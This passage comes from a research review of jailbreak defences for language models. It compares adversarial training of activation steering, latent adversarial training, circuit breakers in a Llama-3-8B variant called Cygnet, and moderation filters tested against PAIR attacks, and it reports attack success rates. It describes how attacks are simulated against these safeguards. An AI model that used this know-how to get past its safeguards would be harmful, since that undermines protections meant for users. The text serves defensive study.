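Chen and colleagues instead use adversarial training to improve the steering itself. When they simulated attacks by looking only for activations that made the model begin with a fixed agreeable phrase, the simulations resembled fewer kinds of real jailbreak and the defense was weaker. In latent adversarial training, by contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues found that aiming for a specific harmful answer worked as well as an untargeted attack in some tests and much better in others. Writing a full harmful answer for each request probably gives more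 varied training than using one opening phrase for all of them.

Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. Its average attack success rate was 0.8%, compared with 3.8% for circuit breakers alone, but the result doesn't show which addition helped. A simpler combination, which none of these comparisons includes, would be to add a refusal vector to a model that already has circuit breakers. The developer would need to recompute the vector after training and check that adding it doesn't move harmful states away from those the model was trained to disrupt.

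### From experiments to hosted products

The researchers ran all these comparisons on open models they controlled, so the results don't show whether companies use steering in their products or use internal signals only to detect and block harmful requests.

A company that hosts a model can also add a separate filter without editing activations or weights. In Assogba and colleagues' tests against PAIR, OpenAI's moderation filter raised safety scores from 17–22 to 36–39 when applied to prompts and to 36–43 when applied to answers. CC-Delta reached 25–36 within the 10-point limit and could go much higher only with larger losses. Assogba and colleagues regard filters and steering as complementary but tested them separately, so it is unknown how much protection they would give together.
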